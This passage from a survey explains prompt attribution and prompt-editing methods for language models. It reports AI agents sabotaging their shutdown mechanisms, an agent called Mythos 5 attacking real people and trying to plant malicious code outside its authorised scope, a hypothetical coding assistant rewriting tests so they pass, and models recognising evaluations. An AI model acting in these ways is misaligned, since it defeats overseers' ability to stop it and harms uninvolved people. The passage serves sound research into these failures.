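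The TokenSHAP paper tests its method by inserting random words into prompts and checking whether they get lower scores than the original words. The average difference was 0.033 for TokenSHAP and 0.019 when Llama 3 rated the words. But it was 0.017 for random scores, which can't distinguish inserted words from original ones. About half of TokenSHAP's difference could therefore be due to chance or to the way the scores were averaged. The paper does not compare TokenSHAP with leave-one-out.

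### Searching for a joint set: JoPA

Chang and colleagues look for a set of tokens that matter together. Their method, first called XPrompt and later JoPA, for joint prompt attribution, searches for the $k$ tokens whose removal lowers the probability of the response the most:

$$\max_{|S| = k}\; p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x \setminus S)$$

A prompt of 100 tokens has 161,700 possible sets of three, which is too many to try. JoPA starts with the $k$ tokens that have the largest gradients, which takes one backward pass. It then repeatedly tries swapping a token in the set for one outside it, with some swaps made more likely by the gradients, and keeps a swap if the probability of the response falls further. Each swap takes one run of the model, and the whole search took about 15 seconds per prompt on a LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion parameters.

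Leave-one-out took 20 to 30 minutes per prompt in the same comparison, but much of that time was avoidable. According to Chang and colleagues, the Captum software they used goes through the response one token at a time, whereas a single run can score a whole fixed response.

The table shows what fraction of the response's original probability remained after masking three tokens, so lower is better. Each row covers about 110 prompts.

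| Model and type of prompt | Random | Integrated gradients | Leave-one-out | JoPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, instructions | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| LLaMA-2, news | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| LLaMA-2, counselling | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Vicuna, instructions | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Vicuna, news | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Vicuna, counselling | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

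JoPA should do best on this test because it searches for the tokens that minimise the number being measured. The size of its lead over leave-one-out is more informative because it indicates how much leave-one-out loses by testing tokens separately. The lead is large only for LLaMA-2 on news. In the other five rows, masking the tokens that leave-one-out selects lowers the number nearly as much. The results are similar when the models write new responses to the masked prompts. For Vicuna, the two methods' scores for how close the new responses are in meaning to the originals differ by 0.01 or less, on a scale where 1 means identical.

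JoPA also gives less detail than a saliency map. It returns a set of tokens without ranking them, and the user has to choose the size of the set in advance.

### Replacing words instead of deleting them

Deleting a word can leave a prompt unlike the text the model was trained on, such as "Joel complains those". *ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) therefore replaces words with plausible alternatives from RoBERTa, an older language model trained to fill in blanks.

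ReAGent starts by giving each prompt token a random score. In each round, it picks 30 percent of the tokens at random, replaces them with tokens predicted by RoBERTa and measures how far the probability of the target token falls. If it falls, the replaced tokens' scores go up and all the others go down. By default, the rounds continue until replacing the 70 percent of tokens with the lowest scores leaves the target among the model's three most likely tokens. The final scores are averages over three runs.

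Replacing many tokens at once helps with redundancy. In about 9 percent of rounds, "publish" and "publishing" would both be replaced, and the probability should fall. But RoBERTa may predict the original word from its context, such as "publish" when "publishing" is still in the prompt, and the replacement then changes nothing.

One test prompt mentions arriving in Tennessee, adds an irrelevant sentence about a phone call and ends with "I was staying in my favorite city,". The model continued with "Nashville". ReAGent gave high scores to "Tennessee" and "city", while integrated gradients highlighted both "Tennessee" and the phone call. Across six GPT and OPT models with up to 6.7 billion parameters, ReAGent had the best average comprehensiveness and sufficiency on all three datasets. The comparison covered seven other methods based on gradients, attention or LIME, but not leave-one-out.

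Plausible replacements may not make the scores more faithful. When Zhao and Shan used random tokens instead of RoBERTa's suggestions, comprehensiveness was higher for all six models and sufficiency was higher for four. But the random version averaged 3,100 to 4,900 rounds, depending on the model, compared with 110 to 360 for RoBERTa, and the extra rounds may have improved its results. The clearest benefit of plausible replacements is that they need fewer runs.

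### Bounded noise: Noiser

Another way to avoid broken sentences is to keep every word but alter its embedding. *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) adds random noise to one token's embedding at a time and limits the noise so that the model's top prediction stays the same.

Suppose the prompt is "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of" and the model predicts "basketball". For each token, Noiser tries ten different amounts of noise to find the largest that leaves "basketball" on top. It then takes the smallest of these limits, $k_{\min}$, which belongs to the most sensitive token. Finally, it adds noise of this size to each token in turn and scores the token by the fall in the probability of "basketball":

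$$s_i = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x_i + k_{\min}\,\mathbf{n})$$

The method uses ten noise vectors $\mathbf{n}$ of normally distributed random numbers to make the results more stable. The search alone takes ten runs per prompt token, compared with one for leave-one-out.

Ghasemi Madani and colleagues also introduced a measure called answerability. They give a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, only the highest-scoring half of the prompt's words and have it predict the original output. The answerability rate is how often the prediction is correct. The answerability score also accounts for how much attribution mass the method put on those words.

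The table gives averages over six models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Faithfulness combines comprehensiveness and sufficiency on a logarithmic scale, where 0 means no better or worse than random scores. The answerability scores are for the prompts about facts.

| Method | Faithfulness: facts | Faithfulness: word pairs | Faithfulness: biographies | Answerability rate | Answerability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
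| Noiser | 1.81 | 5.07 | 5.58 | 45% | 0.44 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.46 | 3.01 | 3.67 | 51% | 0.36 |
| LIME | 0.44 | 0.48 | 1.54 | 39% | 0.28 |
| Input times gradient | 0.59 | 2.40 | 2.04 | 31% | 0.23 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 2.25 | 1.78 | 20% | 0.14 |
| Attention rollout | −0.03 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 16% | 0.08 |

Noiser has a large lead on faithfulness, but these tests set random parts of each token's embedding to zero instead of deleting tokens. This resembles adding noise and may favour Noiser. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues conclude that Noiser is also best on the answerability rate, but leave-one-out is ahead by 6 points in their results. Answerability also measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, because the larger model could guess "basketball" from "LeBron James" even if the smaller one had relied on other words.

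The search for $k_{\min}$ also adds little. Replacing it with a fixed noise scale based on the size of the embeddings lowered average faithfulness on the prompts about facts from 1.81 to 1.72, but raised it for both Gemma models. The fixed scale needs only one run per token for each noise vector, so it is a reasonable choice when compute is limited.

### Does attention explain the output?

The simplest way to turn attention weights into scores is to average the weights that the last position gives each prompt token, over all heads and sometimes all layers. To allow for the mixing of information between positions, attention rollout tries to trace it back to the original tokens by multiplying the tables of attention weights from successive layers:

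$$R = \hat{A}_L\,\hat{A}_{L-1}\cdots\hat{A}_1, \qquad \hat{A}_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(A_\ell + I)$$

Here $A_\ell$ is the table for layer $\ell$, averaged over heads. The identity matrix $I$ represents what each position keeps from the layer before. Suppose a model has two layers. In the second, the last position gives "about" a weight of 0.8, and in the first, "about" gives "complains" a weight of 0.7. We halve both weights and multiply them, so this path adds 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14 to the score of "complains".

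Rollout treats attention weights as the amounts of information that move between positions. But a large weight may apply to a vector that the rest of the network hardly uses, and rollout leaves out the feed-forward steps. In Zhao and Shan's tests, rollout's scores were rarely distinguishable from random ones.

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain anything. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) summarise the case against in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. Jain and Wallace found that the weights correlated poorly with gradients and other measures of importance, and that one could often change the weights without changing the output much. Serrano and Smith found that a weight helps predict the effect of setting it to zero, but that gradients predict this better. According to Shilpika and colleagues, Wiegreffe and Pinter countered that the answer depends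 on how one defines and tests an explanation.

Changing the attention and observing the output avoids part of this dispute, because it doesn't assume that a large weight has a large effect. *AtMan* (2023) turns down the model's attention to one token and measures how the output changes. It can also turn down tokens with similar embeddings at the same time, which should help with pairs like "publish" and "publishing". It needs no gradients, so it uses less memory than gradient methods, but it still requires a separate model run for each token.

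### Learning which attention heads to use

Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspected that averaging was the problem, because attention heads do different things and an average over all of them mixes the useful ones with the rest. In one of their examples, the prompt contains a report on a football game and asks how long Neil Rackers' shortest field goal was. When Phi-3.5-mini listed his three field goals, one head in layer 19 gave high weights to the three distances, "27", "21" and "25". Two other heads focused on unrelated parts of the report.

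Their method, AT2, learns how much to rely on each head. The score of prompt token $i$ is

$$s_i = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\,a_{\ell h}(i)$$

where $a_{\ell h}(i)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to the token, averaged over the tokens of the response. The coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$ are the same for every prompt.

AT2 learns its coefficients from the effects of hiding tokens. For each of 2,000 training examples, Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid a random subset of the context tokens, half of them on average, from the model's attention and recorded the probability of the original response. They did this 32 times per example. They then adjusted the coefficients to maximize the correlation between the total score of the visible tokens and the response's probability.

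Hiding half the tokens at random also handles redundancy better than leave-one-out, because two redundant words are both hidden in a quarter of the runs. In the game where either word is enough, the best linear fit to all four combinations gives each word a coefficient of ½, the same as its Shapley value. But the fit isn't exact, since it predicts 1.25 with both words, 0.75 with one and 0.25 with neither, when the correct values are 1, 1 and 0.

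The main alternative to AT2 is to fit a separate linear model for every prompt, which takes 32 to 256 runs per prompt. AT2 performed about as well as this method did with many runs, and consistently better than gradients or average attention. One test measured how far the response's log probability fell after removing the five highest-scored tokens or sentences. Another checked whether the scores predicted the effects of hiding random sets of them. AT2 did well even on Phi-3.5-mini, for which average attention was quite inaccurate. Coefficients from a general set of instructions worked about as well as coefficients from the task itself.

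Training takes the equivalent of about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a new response takes less than half the time of a single run, even if the software has to recompute the attention weights. Fitting a new model for each prompt instead would take as many runs as training after 2,000 prompts at 32 runs each, or after 250 prompts at 256 runs each.

These results weaken the case against attention as an explanation. The attention weights contain enough information to predict what happens when tokens are hidden, but extracting it requires an experiment on each model. The tests also measure the same effect that AT2 learns to predict, so if hiding tokens is a poor measure of what a model uses, AT2 has the same fault.

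Pruning the context provides more independent evidence, because it measures whether answers improve. In HotpotQA, each question comes with several passages, of which only two are relevant. Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept the passages with the highest AT2 scores and asked the question again. Over 4,000 questions, this improved the answers more than pruning with average attention or with a separate linear model based on 32 runs. Besides generating the new answer, it took less computation than one additional run. Giving the model only the two relevant passages improved the answers substantially, so irrelevant text was clearly making these models' answers worse.

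### When only probabilities are available

Like leave-one-out and ReAGent, the attribution score of Shilpika and colleagues needs only output probabilities. Their method doesn't delete a token or choose one replacement. It averages over everything that could have stood in the token's place:

$$A_i = \log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{\sum_v B(v)\,p(y \mid x_{i \to v})}$$

Here $x_{i \to v}$ is the prompt with token $v$ in position $i$, and $B(v)$ is how likely $v$ is in that position given the rest of the prompt. Language models predict each token only from the tokens before it, so the method gets $B(v)$ from Bayes' rule. For each $v$, it multiplies the probability of $v$ given the earlier tokens by the probability of the later tokens given the earlier tokens and $v$, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

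For example, the last word of the prompt "Joel complains about those" might be either "those", with a probability of 0.25, or "that", with a probability of 0.75. If "drivers" has a probability of 0.02 after "those" and 0.001 after "that", its average probability is 0.25 × 0.02 + 0.75 × 0.001 = 0.00575. The score of "those" is then log(0.02 / 0.00575), or about 1.25. If "those" had a probability of 0.99 instead, its score would be only about 0.01. Much like leave-one-out, this method gives almost no credit to a word that the rest of the prompt already implies.

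A negative score means the model would have been more likely to give the same response with other words in that position. In one case, Llama 3.2 1B gave a rambling answer to a question about the Cassini space probe. The prompt began with "Passage", which the tokeniser split into "Pass" and "age", and "age" had a negative score. One of the tokens the model preferred there was "entence", as in "Sentence". When the researchers changed "Passage" to "Sentence", the model began its response with "The answer is 1997". Even the nonsense word "Passentence" had the same effect.

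The method requires a lot of computation. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so a prompt of ten tokens requires about 500,000 variants, and newer models have larger vocabularies. Shilpika and colleagues suggest using only the most likely replacements in future. They compared the method with five others on six models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, and it was usually better or close behind, but the evidence is weak because they used only seven prompts. The method also needs the probability of a fixed response after every variant, which an interface that lists only the most likely next tokens doesn't provide.

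### When only text is available

Leap, an interpretability company, released PIZZA, a tool that can score prompts for closed models. It removes or replaces words and measures the change in either the response's probability or its meaning, which it compares using text embeddings. In one example, Mary puts an apple in a box labelled "pencils", John enters the room, and the prompt asks what he thinks is in the box, with the instruction "Answer in 1 word". GPT-3.5 got this wrong. The highest scores were 0.36 for "apple", 0.32 for "Mary" and 0.31 for "word", while each piece of "pencils" got 0.09. When Leap changed the instruction, the answer improved.

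Testing every token takes about one call to the model per token. To save calls, PIZZA can first remove large chunks of the prompt and then split only the chunks whose removal changes the output. This works well when a few words in a long prompt matter, but in a bad case it can take four times as many calls as there are tokens. Removing chunks also makes redundancy a bigger problem. If "publish" and "publishing" are in different chunks, removing either chunk may change little, and PIZZA would then discard both without testing the words in them.

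Even a few hundred calls per prompt may be too many for someone who checks a lot of responses. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* makes all its calls in advance, to collect responses to 20,000 prompts. It then trains a small network to tell real pairs of prompt and response sentences from mismatched ones, and a second network to pick out the prompt sentences that best fit a given response sentence. After that, scoring a prompt takes no calls to the original model. A text-only version of LIME takes up to 1,000 calls per prompt, so it can use as many calls on 20 prompts as this method uses in total.

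The paper tested the method on short biographies that two open models had written from lists of facts. The model then wrote one new biography from only the chosen facts and another from only the remaining ones. The table shows how much better the first new biography supported the original sentence than the second did, so higher numbers are better.

| How the facts were chosen | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
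|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| By matching words with the response | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| By asking the model itself | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| By the trained networks | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| By asking Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| By text-only LIME | 0.13 | 0.25 |

The trained networks come close to LIME here with a fraction of the computation, but they are much further behind on other measures. When the test compares how similar the sentences are, the networks score 0.02 for both models and LIME scores 0.30. When it uses the probability of the original sentence, the networks score 0.12 and 0.20, and LIME scores 0.42 for both models.

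A likely reason is that the trained networks never remove anything from the prompt they are explaining. They have learned which prompt sentences usually go with which responses, so they could miss a case where the model relied on something unusual. LIME takes more compute because it tests the model on the prompt being explained, but the extra compute is probably justified for surprising outputs.

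## Editing a question or instruction to find what caused the behaviour

An investigator who suspects that a particular word or sentence caused the behaviour can write a second version of the prompt that still makes sense, run both versions many times, and compare how often the behaviour occurs. Masking can test every word of a prompt, but it often leaves text that nobody would write. Editing is a form of question-token analysis that needs only the model's output. It suits agents that take hundreds of steps, where no single output token is worth explaining. Mudrakarta and colleagues tested their prefixes this way in 2018, using gradients to find candidate words. More recent investigators have based their edits on the model's own reasoning or on objections to earlier experiments.

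### Designing the comparison

Suppose a coding assistant gets the instruction "Please fix the failing test in this project as quickly as possible". In some runs, it rewrites the test so that it passes instead of fixing the faulty code. The phrase "as quickly as possible" may encourage this. The simplest way to test this is to delete the phrase and keep everything else the same, including the model version, settings and tools.

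Any edit might change the rate a little, so the experiment also needs control edits. One control deletes a word that shouldn't matter, here "Please". Another rephrases the suspect words, to check whether the effect comes from their meaning. The counts below are invented.

| Version | Runs | Runs that rewrote the test | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Without "as quickly as possible" | 200 | 36 | 18% |
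| Without "Please" | 200 | 57 | 28.5% |
| "As fast as you can" instead | 200 | 63 | 31.5% |

Models usually choose their tokens with some randomness, so two batches of runs on the same prompt would also give different counts. A 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between two rates allows for this:

$$\hat p_A - \hat p_B \;\pm\; 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_A(1-\hat p_A)}{n_A} + \frac{\hat p_B(1-\hat p_B)}{n_B}}$$

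Here $\hat p_A$ and $\hat p_B$ are the observed rates, and $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of runs. Deleting the suspect phrase lowered the rate by 12 percentage points, with an interval from 3.7 to 20.3, so the phrase probably matters, but the effect could be small or large. Deleting the phrase lowered the rate by 10.5 points more than deleting "Please" did, with an interval from 2.3 to 18.7, so the effect is unlikely to come from deleting just any word. With only 20 runs per version, the margin would be about ±26 points, and the same rates would be very weak evidence. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs.

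The formula fails when a version never produces the behaviour, because it gives that version a margin of zero. If the true rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no cases in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5 percent when $p$ is about $3/n$. So after 200 runs with no cases, a true rate of up to about 1.5 percent is still quite possible.

All 800 runs here use the same project, and the phrase might have no effect in another, so a general claim needs runs on many projects. Trying many edits also raises the chance of a false positive. If 20 edits have no effect, the probability that at least one 95 percent interval excludes zero is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64 percent. An investigator who finds a promising edit this way should test it again on fresh runs.

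### Changed names, changed numbers and irrelevant clauses

In 2024, researchers at Apple applied this approach to school mathematics in the GSM-Symbolic benchmark. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, an older collection of word problems, into templates that a program could fill with new names and numbers. The solution steps stayed the same, so a model that could solve the original question should have been able to solve the new ones.

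Accuracy usually fell, and changing the numbers lowered it more than changing the names. This may be because the models had seen the original questions in training and partly remembered them. But new numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, as when 7 × 8 becomes 47 × 68, so this edit may change both how familiar the question is and how hard it is. New numbers with as many digits as the originals would test memory better.

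Another set of questions included a clause that sounded relevant but didn't change the correct answer. In one, a man picks kiwis on three days, and five of the last day's kiwis are smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. The worst-affected model's accuracy fell by about 65 percent, far too much to be chance. Small differences are harder to interpret. A model that gets 90 percent right on 100 questions has a standard error of 3 points, so a 2-point fall on one such set could easily be chance.

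These figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, so they are a poor guide to current ones. Anyone can test a current model by generating new questions from the templates and rerunning the comparison.

### Instructions to allow a shutdown

Prompt edits were also central to a dispute about why some AI agents interfere with their own shutdown. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, gave models simple maths problems. Partway through, the models received a notice that the computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs.

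The researchers then added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), o3 still sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 runs, codex-mini in 12 and o4-mini in 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in every run with this instruction.

The instruction clearly made a large difference to o3, but the remaining cases needed an explanation. One possibility was a survival drive, a tendency to avoid shutdown for its own sake. Another was that the models had conflicting instructions, because they couldn't finish the problems if they allowed the shutdown.

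Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by Rajamanoharan and Nanda (July 2025), tested these explanations on Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar environment. The model had to run a command to get each new problem, then submit all its answers at the end. On the third request, it saw a notice that the next request would shut down the machine. To comply, the model had to make that request and lose its chance to submit the answers.

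| What the model was told | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| To shut down only after submitting its answers | 100% |

Each row covers 1,000 runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 of their runs for each of the last three versions. No failures in 1,000 runs means the true failure rate is probably below 0.3 percent, but only for these prompts in this environment.

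Google DeepMind's researchers counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as a failure, including reading a file or trying to submit answers early. The 93 percent in the first row is therefore not the rate at which Gemini sabotaged the shutdown. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so the two sets of rates are not comparable.

The last row is the best evidence that the conflict caused the failures, because its edit removes the conflict without telling the model which instruction matters more. A model with a strong survival drive would have as much reason to avoid shutdown after submitting its answers as before.

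The cause of the increase from 84 to 100 percent is less clear, because that edit both set the order of precedence and told the model to keep requesting problems. The researchers added the request instruction because Gemini sometimes made no request, apparently treating this as the way to accept the shutdown. Some of the 16-point gain may therefore come from clarifying the command.

### Palisade's own variants

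Palisade had already tested the conflict explanation in response to earlier commenters. Schlatter and colleagues wrote four versions of the instruction, all telling the model to allow shutdown "even if you have not completed the task". The first was a plain request. The second presented shutdown as a formal exception, called "Condition 1". The third added "IMPORTANT" and "YOU MUST", and the fourth also said that the instruction "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

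Clearer instructions reduced sabotage, but OpenAI's reasoning models often continued it. Codex-mini prevented shutdown in 47 percent of runs even when told to allow it with the task unfinished. The figure was 12 percent with the original, less clear instruction, but Palisade had also changed the setup, so comparing the two figures doesn't isolate the effect of the wording. The change with the largest effect was moving the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers put their own instructions. This effect is surprising because OpenAI trains its models to prioritise developers' instructions over users', and Schlatter and colleagues have no explanation for it.

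Google DeepMind's researchers then tried Palisade's prompts in their environment and found them less effective than their own prompts. So two instructions that seem equally clear to a person can have different effects. The researchers concluded that the model's sensitivity to wording is evidence against a strong survival drive, but that it makes this environment too noisy to measure a weak one.

The two groups also got different results when they warned models that shutdown would be permanent. Palisade told models that the computer held their only copy and that they would "never run again", and sabotage rose substantially in every model tested. Google DeepMind's warning about being wiped and replaced had no effect, but it was combined with an instruction that shutdown takes precedence. That could explain the difference if such a threat matters only when the instructions leave room for doubt.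 Testing this would take four versions of one prompt, with the threat present or absent and the order of precedence clear or unclear.

A reader who commented on Palisade's post suspected that reasoning models act as if they were still in training, where a program scores their answers, and so rewrote the instructions as a scoring rule. The model would earn points for solving maths problems until it received a shutdown notice, after which only shutting down would earn points. In 100 runs each, o3 and o4-mini never avoided shutdown, and codex-mini did so once. When a line like "never run again" was added, o4-mini avoided shutdown twice and the other two models never did.

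These results are further evidence against a survival drive in these models, but they don't show that the scoring rule was responsible, because the reader had also clarified how to submit answers and removed an inconsistent use of the word "task". The best test is o3, because the reader had adjusted the prompt using o4-mini and codex-mini.

Commenters on Google DeepMind's post disagreed about what it implies when an instruction stops a model from avoiding shutdown. One argued that the model may well recognise that staying on would help it finish its task, but give more weight to an explicit instruction. The instruction would then stop this behaviour, but the same reasoning could still produce others that nobody had thought to forbid. A reply distinguished avoiding shutdown to finish a task from a general tendency towards self-preservation. On that view, the experiments give evidence only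 of the first.

The reply fits the data better, since all three models complied once they had submitted their answers. But the first commenter is right that an edit can suppress a behaviour without revealing the reasoning behind it. An agent that doesn't comply because its task is unfinished is also a problem for someone who needs to stop it mid-task. Google DeepMind's researchers agree that this is a legitimate concern, although they classify it as a risk of accidents rather than as a model pursuing its own agenda.

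In February 2026, Palisade Research reported a similar test with a robot. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced resistance in simulated trials but did not eliminate it. In its December 2025 fundraising post, *Help keep AI under human control*, Palisade acknowledged that behavioural research mostly produces "existence proofs", which show that a model can do something under some conditions. It planned to vary prompts, environments and model versions systematically to find out when the behaviour occurs.

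### Replaying the UK incident

A more serious case began with a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. The agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but they could also access the real internet. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of these 10 runs were among the 43 that used its model Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

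Mythos 5 had called its targets "personas", which suggests it thought they were characters in the exercise. If that was why it attacked, telling it they were real should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident with edited text.

Long tasks produce more text than a model can read at once, so the software periodically has the model summarise its progress and continue from the summary. The researchers edited the summary from just before the malicious submission and let the model continue from it for up to 50 turns. A second model simulated the results of the first model's commands, so nothing the first model did reached the internet.

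Every version replaced misleading words, such as "personas", with neutral ones. The researchers then added up to 16 clarifications. Some indicated that the accounts belonged to real people whose history predated the exercise, and others indicated that the internet connection was live. One stated that the attack would have consequences for real people, and another that the accounts were outside the authorised targets. The researchers did 25 runs of Mythos 5 at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. They counted any attempt or preparation to harm the maintainer as continuing the attack.

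The clarifications did not lower the rate. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs. The lower bound of a confidence interval suited to small samples is 87 percent.

The clarifications did change Mythos 5's answers to direct questions. After about four clarifications, most of the answers were that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. The attacks continued even when the model answered correctly about the maintainer, so a mistaken belief that the maintainer was simulated can't be the whole explanation.

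The plan may have influenced the stated belief. In the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, Järviniemi and colleagues also asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. Its answers described the maintainer as simulated more often as the attack went on. They used another model, Claude Opus 5, to check whether anything in the command results supported a link between the maintainer and the exercise. It found evidence against a link in 18 runs, no evidence either way in 6 and evidence for a link in 1. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they did not have the information about training needed to check this.

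A direct prohibition worked much better. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs (12 percent, with an interval from 4 to 30 percent). The model therefore responded to the summary, but an explicit order had far more effect than facts that should have made the order unnecessary. That rate is still alarming when the text forbids the action outright. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that such limits would normally be in the system prompt or the user's message. Mythos 5 might follow them more reliably there, but Palisade's experience with system prompts is a reason to test this.

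The edited summaries were also inconsistent, because they still contained the model's plan to continue the attack alongside statements that its targets were real and out of scope. A model that had known this from the start might never have made the plan, so the replay is better evidence about whether new information stops an attack than about what started it. One clarification also said that the attack would not help to reach the protected data. The model's persistence is more striking because this gave it a practical reason to stop as well as an ethical one.

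The researchers also gave the edited summaries to other models. Six of the seven in their main comparison, including Mythos 5, frequently continued the attack under conditions where they said it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The size of this gap between what the models said and did depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether a real person would be harmed, the gap was clear only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

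### When an edit makes the prompt look like a test

An edit can also change behaviour by changing how the model interprets the situation. Schlatter and colleagues think models probably recognised the "never run again" warning as fiction. Similarly, a heading in capital letters that forbids an attack might lead a model to infer that someone is testing whether it will attack. The attack rate would fall whether the model was obeying the instruction or behaving well because it inferred that it was being tested.

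Where researchers can read a model's reasoning tokens, they can look for signs of this. Google DeepMind's researchers counted how often Gemini's reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. It did so in 33 percent of failures without an advance warning and 89 percent of failures with one. This increase doesn't show that the warning made Gemini more suspicious, because there were far fewer failures with the warning. Per 1,000 runs, failures that included this thought fell from about 310 to 140, while the warning prevented nearly all the others, which fell from about 620 to fewer than 20.

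The same difficulty affects comparisons between models. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 1 percent and Opus 5.5 in none. However, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as intended) in only 2 percent of runs. The newer Anthropic models did so much more often, so their better behaviour may be partly due to recognising the test. In 89 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated that the results of its commands were fabricated. The researchers left it out of the main analysis of the replay because it was so often aware of the simulation.

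Discarding runs in which the model suspects a test can make the estimate of an edit's effect less accurate. Suppose a model attacks in 50 of 100 runs, and an edit's only effect is that the model now mentions a possible test in the 50 harmless runs. Discarding those runs raises the measured attack rate from 50 to 100 percent, although the edit neither caused nor prevented any attacks.

A better solution is a control edit. The "DO NOT ATTACK" section could be replaced with one of the same length, also in capitals, that forbids something irrelevant, such as changing the computer's time zone. If the attack rate stayed high, the form of the warning could not explain the fall to 3 in 25. But the control would not make the prompt look like a test of attacks, so it could not show whether the fall came from the prohibition itself or from the prompt's resemblance to such a test.

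## A test with a known answer: one relevant sentence in a long prompt

Attribution scores are easier to judge when researchers know in advance which words a model has to use. Bastings and colleagues trained models to depend on invented tokens. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, avoided this training by hiding a made-up password in a long, unrelated text and asking the model for it. Every earlier method they tested put most of its attribution mass on the unrelated text, and the share grew as the text got longer. But part of this result comes from how they measured it.

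### The hidden password

The design adapts the needle-in-a-haystack test, which *HISA* (2026) traces to Kamradt in 2023. The original test checks whether a model can find one fact in a long text. Current models find this easy; DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, was almost always right in *HISA*'s tests, even in texts of 128,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues instead check whether a saliency method can find the sentence that the model's answer came from.

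Each prompt starts with a system prompt instructing the model to answer briefly and only from the document. Unrelated text follows, such as an essay about a weekend on an island off the coast of Maine. One sentence within the essay gives "Yin" as the password to "the zone of Hagazin". The prompt ends with a question about the password, followed by "Your answer is:". Hagazin doesn't exist, so the model can't have learned its password in training.

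The researchers first check that the model answers correctly. Each saliency method then scores every prompt token for its contribution to "Yin", and the researchers rescale the scores to add up to one. The hit ratio is the attribution mass on the parts that should matter:

$$\text{hit ratio} = \frac{\text{score of system prompt} + \text{score of secret} + \text{score of question}}{\text{total score}}$$

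A perfect method would get 100 percent. The results are averages over different positions of the secret, from 10 to 90 percent of the way through the text.

For LLaMA-2-7B, the three relevant parts total about 75 tokens at every prompt length. Uniform scores, the same for every token, therefore give a hit ratio of 7.5 percent at 1,000 tokens and 1.9 percent at 4,000.

| Method | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
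|---|---|---|
| Uniform scores | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Gradient norm | 11.5% | 2.3% |
| Input times gradient | 12.2% | 1.7% |
| TDD | 15.6% | 3.4% |
| TokenSHAP | 17.7% | 5.2% |
| AtMan | 19.9% | 4.3% |
| AT2 | 21.2% | 6.6% |

AT2, which learns how much weight to give each attention head, had the best hit ratio at both lengths. Even at 1,000 tokens, nearly four fifths of its attribution mass fell on the unrelated text. At 4,000 tokens, input times gradient did worse than giving every token the same score. On Mistral 7B, which accepts longer prompts, AT2's hit ratio was 5.6 percent at 10,000 tokens.

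In one example of a saliency map from AT2, much of the misplaced score is on punctuation and common words like "the" and "of". Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing methods give high scores to tokens that attract attention because they are frequent or prominent, whether or not they affect the answer.

### Attention bias optimization

Zhang and colleagues developed their method after an experiment with three contradictory passwords in one prompt, "Yin", "Vin" and "Kin". The model consistently answered with the first. They then increased its attention to the sentence with "Vin" by adding a number, called a bias, to the attention scores of that sentence's tokens before the softmax turned the scores into weights. As the bias grew, the probability of "Vin" rose from about 14 to about 40 percent, and the model's answer changed from "Yin" to "Vin".

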